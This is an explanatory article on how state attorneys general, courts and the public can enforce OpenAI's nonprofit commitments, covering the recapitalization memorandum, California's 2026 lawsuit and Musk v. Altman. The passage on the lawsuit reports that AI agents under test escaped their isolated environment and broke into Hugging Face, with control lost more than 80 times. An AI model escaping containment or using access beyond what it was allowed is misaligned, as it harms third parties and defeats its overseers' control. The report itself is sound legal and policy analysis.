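Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises any charity that holds assets in the state, wherever it is incorporated. In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta's office signed the memorandum for California. The conditions in the two documents are very similar.

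| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and follows the OpenAI Charter | The Foundation can consent to a change in the company's mission |
| Safety | Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and the Foundation's committee can halt a release | OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" |
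| Board independence | At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, and most company directors are independent | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
| Notice of changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | The list does not include share sales or changes to the warrant |
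| The Foundation's assets | The Foundation uses them for its charitable purpose | There is no minimum stake, sale price or yearly payout |

Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". In a brief passage of the memorandum, OpenAI acknowledged that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California and agreed that it would carry out the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation, which it already had to do.

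The conditions therefore protect the Foundation's control of the company much better than they protect its money. If the Foundation sold a tenth of its shares too cheaply, or let the company rewrite the warrant, the memorandum would not require it to tell California beforehand. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give up all its Class N shares. The state would presumably receive notice of that, because it would change who controls the company, but it could not veto the change. To stop it, Bonta would have to persuade a judge within 21 days or try to reverse it later.

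OpenAI also agreed to give the state information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain checked the agreed conditions in September 2026 and marked most of them as met or presumed met. It listed three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts on safety issues, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the independence of most company directors. OpenAI had not yet published its first yearly report. The group relied on public information and had to presume a good deal, because OpenAI keeps the contracts behind several of the conditions private.

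### What the attorneys general can do about a broken condition

The memorandum sets no fines and no automatic consequences for breaking a condition. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. This should work well for a simple obligation, such as appointing a director or publishing a report. It would be much harder to prove that directors had thought about revenue while deciding a safety question.

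Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. If OpenAI concealed an important fact, he could also argue that his agreement no longer holds. Even then, a judge might hesitate to undo the whole transaction, because investors relied on it when they committed more than $100 billion to the company. An order giving the Foundation more shares would be less disruptive.

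Delaware's press release does not mention penalties either. Jennings could sue the Foundation's directors in the state's Court of Chancery for failing in their duties. Delaware law also lets the attorney general ask that court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but revoking the Foundation's charter would close the charity whose beneficiaries she represents.

Both officials also have reasons to avoid a legal fight. Lawsuits against a company with OpenAI's resources are slow and expensive. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is the company's promise to keep its headquarters there. California may therefore be reluctant to drive OpenAI away, although Bonta sued it a year later.

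### California's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced the subpoena. On 16 November he sued both the company and the Foundation.

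The suit does not allege a breach of the memorandum. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or deceptive business practices, and under its public nuisance law. He could have made the same claims against an AI developer that had no affiliated charity.

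Bonta has not explained this choice, but the ordinary laws are probably easier to use. He can try to show that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without proving what its directors were thinking. The Unfair Competition Law also sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total may be small. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and if a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

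Any money the Foundation paid would come from assets it must use for the public, so a fine would be a strange way to protect its beneficiaries. But an order requiring its directors to supervise the company more closely could help the public.

Some of Bonta's allegations still bear on the memorandum. He accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety. The memorandum requires company directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, a rule meant to prevent this. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had agreed in the memorandum to give his office timely information about its operations. If the court accepts these allegations, Bonta would have a better basis for a second case about the memorandum's conditions.

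OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Delaware is not a party to the suit, and Jennings does not appear to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking her conditions.

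Neither state has gone to court over the caps, the 26% stake or the warrant. Bonta has sued OpenAI over safety, but that doesn't make a suit over money much more likely, because he has already agreed not to object to the exchange.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk had a better chance than most outsiders of getting a court to hear him, because he had given the nonprofit about $38 million. Donors usually lose any say over a gift once a charity accepts it, unless the gift created a charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given his money to a charity that would develop AI for the public, and that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by building a business for investors on top of it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit.

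OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts carried no conditions. If so, the nonprofit could use them for anything within its charitable purpose, which might well include setting up a company to raise money for its research. PBS reported that Altman and other founders also said Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm all along.

Before a court could decide who was right, Musk had to show that he had sued in time. The AI Report's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI on Statute of Limitations* gives the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the charitable trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before 5 August 2021. For the unjust enrichment claim, the cutoff was 5 August 2022. OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, well before either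 date.

Musk's side therefore argued that OpenAI did not complete the breach until its January 2023 agreement with Microsoft. On this theory, a charity could own a business that paid investors a limited return, but not one whose limit no longer restricted returns much. Musk testified that whether a capped structure was legitimate "depends on how high the cap is".

That principle is sensible, and it explains why a donor might tolerate the 2019 structure but object to a later one. But it also helped OpenAI, because the 100-times cap had been public since 2019, and Musk could have sued years earlier if he already thought it "super high".

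OpenAI's lawyers had other evidence of Musk's early doubts. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in 2017 and stopped paying the nonprofit's rent in 2020. In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The article argues on Musk's behalf that if this evidence had settled the matter, Judge Gonzalez Rogers would have dismissed the case before trial. Suspecting that a charity has changed is also different from knowing that it has broken a trust, and the terms of the 2023 agreement were private when OpenAI signed it.

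Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion. His expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated that OpenAI had gained $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from Musk's support and that Microsoft had gained $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion. He attributed part of the value of the nonprofit's stake to Musk's money and other help, much as if Musk had been an early investor in a startup. The top of Musk's range is about 3,500 times what he gave. First-round investors, who took a similar risk a few years later, could have earned at most 100 times their money.

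The comparison with investors is less damaging if the money was for the nonprofit, as Musk asked, because he would not have earned a return himself. With a 22% stake, the Foundation would bear 22% of anything the company paid, so an award of $109.4 billion from the company would leave it about $85 billion better off. A more basic limitation for assessing the 2019 promise is that Wazzan measured what others had gained from Musk's support, which does not show what the nonprofit lost when the caps rose or when it exchanged the residual for shares.

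OpenAI described the suit very differently. Three weeks before the trial, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to both attorneys general that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", and urged them to investigate him. Bloomberg Law reported the letter in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI said in the letter that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion *from* its nonprofit. Musk's rival company gives him an obvious motive to harm OpenAI, but his claim could still be valid.

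On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that both claims were filed too late. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims "as untimely", as PC Gamer's *Took too long now your case is gone* reported. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether the 2023 agreement broke it, or whether the shares were a fair price for the residual.

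Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He called the ruling a precedent "to loot charities". He would first have to overturn the finding on timing, and appeals courts rarely reject a trial judge's findings of fact. If he succeeded, the case would probably return to the trial court to decide the rest.

Musk's complaint about the precedent is overstated, because the ruling does not stop an attorney general from suing. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so if the January 2023 agreement was a breach, he could challenge it until January 2033. The memorandum probably would not prevent this, since it applies to the recapitalization and preserves both sides' rights over any other transaction. The attorney general would have to show that the nonprofit harmed its charitable purpose by agreeing to let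 Microsoft's cap grow, and that it later received fewer shares as a result. That would be a difficult case, but it would not depend on why Musk stopped donating in 2017.

### What members of the public can do

Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose. One practical reason to leave enforcement to the attorney general is that a charity for all of humanity could otherwise be sued by anyone, and would have to spend its money on lawyers. A competitor could also sue to slow the charity down, which is what OpenAI says Musk is doing.

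The rule leaves the public dependent on officials who have many other duties. Jennings represents all of humanity in her dealings with OpenAI, and people everywhere have the same interest in the Foundation's assets. But only the voters of Delaware, a state of about one million people, can remove her from office.

Courts sometimes make an exception for people with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a charitable nursing home that is about to close. It would be hard to claim such an interest in OpenAI, because its mission covers everyone equally. California's attorney general can also grant a private person relator status, which lets them sue on the state's behalf. This could save the state some work, but it still requires his permission.

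California's nonprofit law also lets a charity's officers and directors sue over a breach of charitable trust. Kolter or Christiano might try to sue under it without the support of the other nine directors. OpenAI could object that the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and that the California statute does not apply.

Most people who want to influence the Foundation have therefore had to petition the officials who can sue. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit his agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). It also asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). Withheld details would matter because Bonta's agreement not to object depended on receiving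 complete information.

Bonta has no duty to grant such a request, and he has not reopened the agreement. Petitions have still had some effect, since OpenAI cited its talks with civic leaders as one reason for leaving the nonprofit in control in May 2025. The campaigners had less success with the money, possibly because it is easier to understand and demand that the nonprofit stay in charge than that it get a higher price for a residual nobody could value.

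In early 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a bill to stop AI charities like OpenAI from converting to for-profit companies. That spring she replaced its text with unrelated provisions on aircraft liens. The original bill would have blocked these conversions but would not have given ordinary citizens a right to sue. A law could let, say, a thousand residents jointly challenge a charity's largest transactions, though it would also lead to more lawsuits.

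OpenAI's planned stock market listing would give some members of the public a limited ability to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to weigh its public purpose, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A union pension fund or a group of campaigners could afford that and argue in court that the directors had ignored the mission. However, this right would not let them demand a larger stake for the Foundation or the return of the caps.
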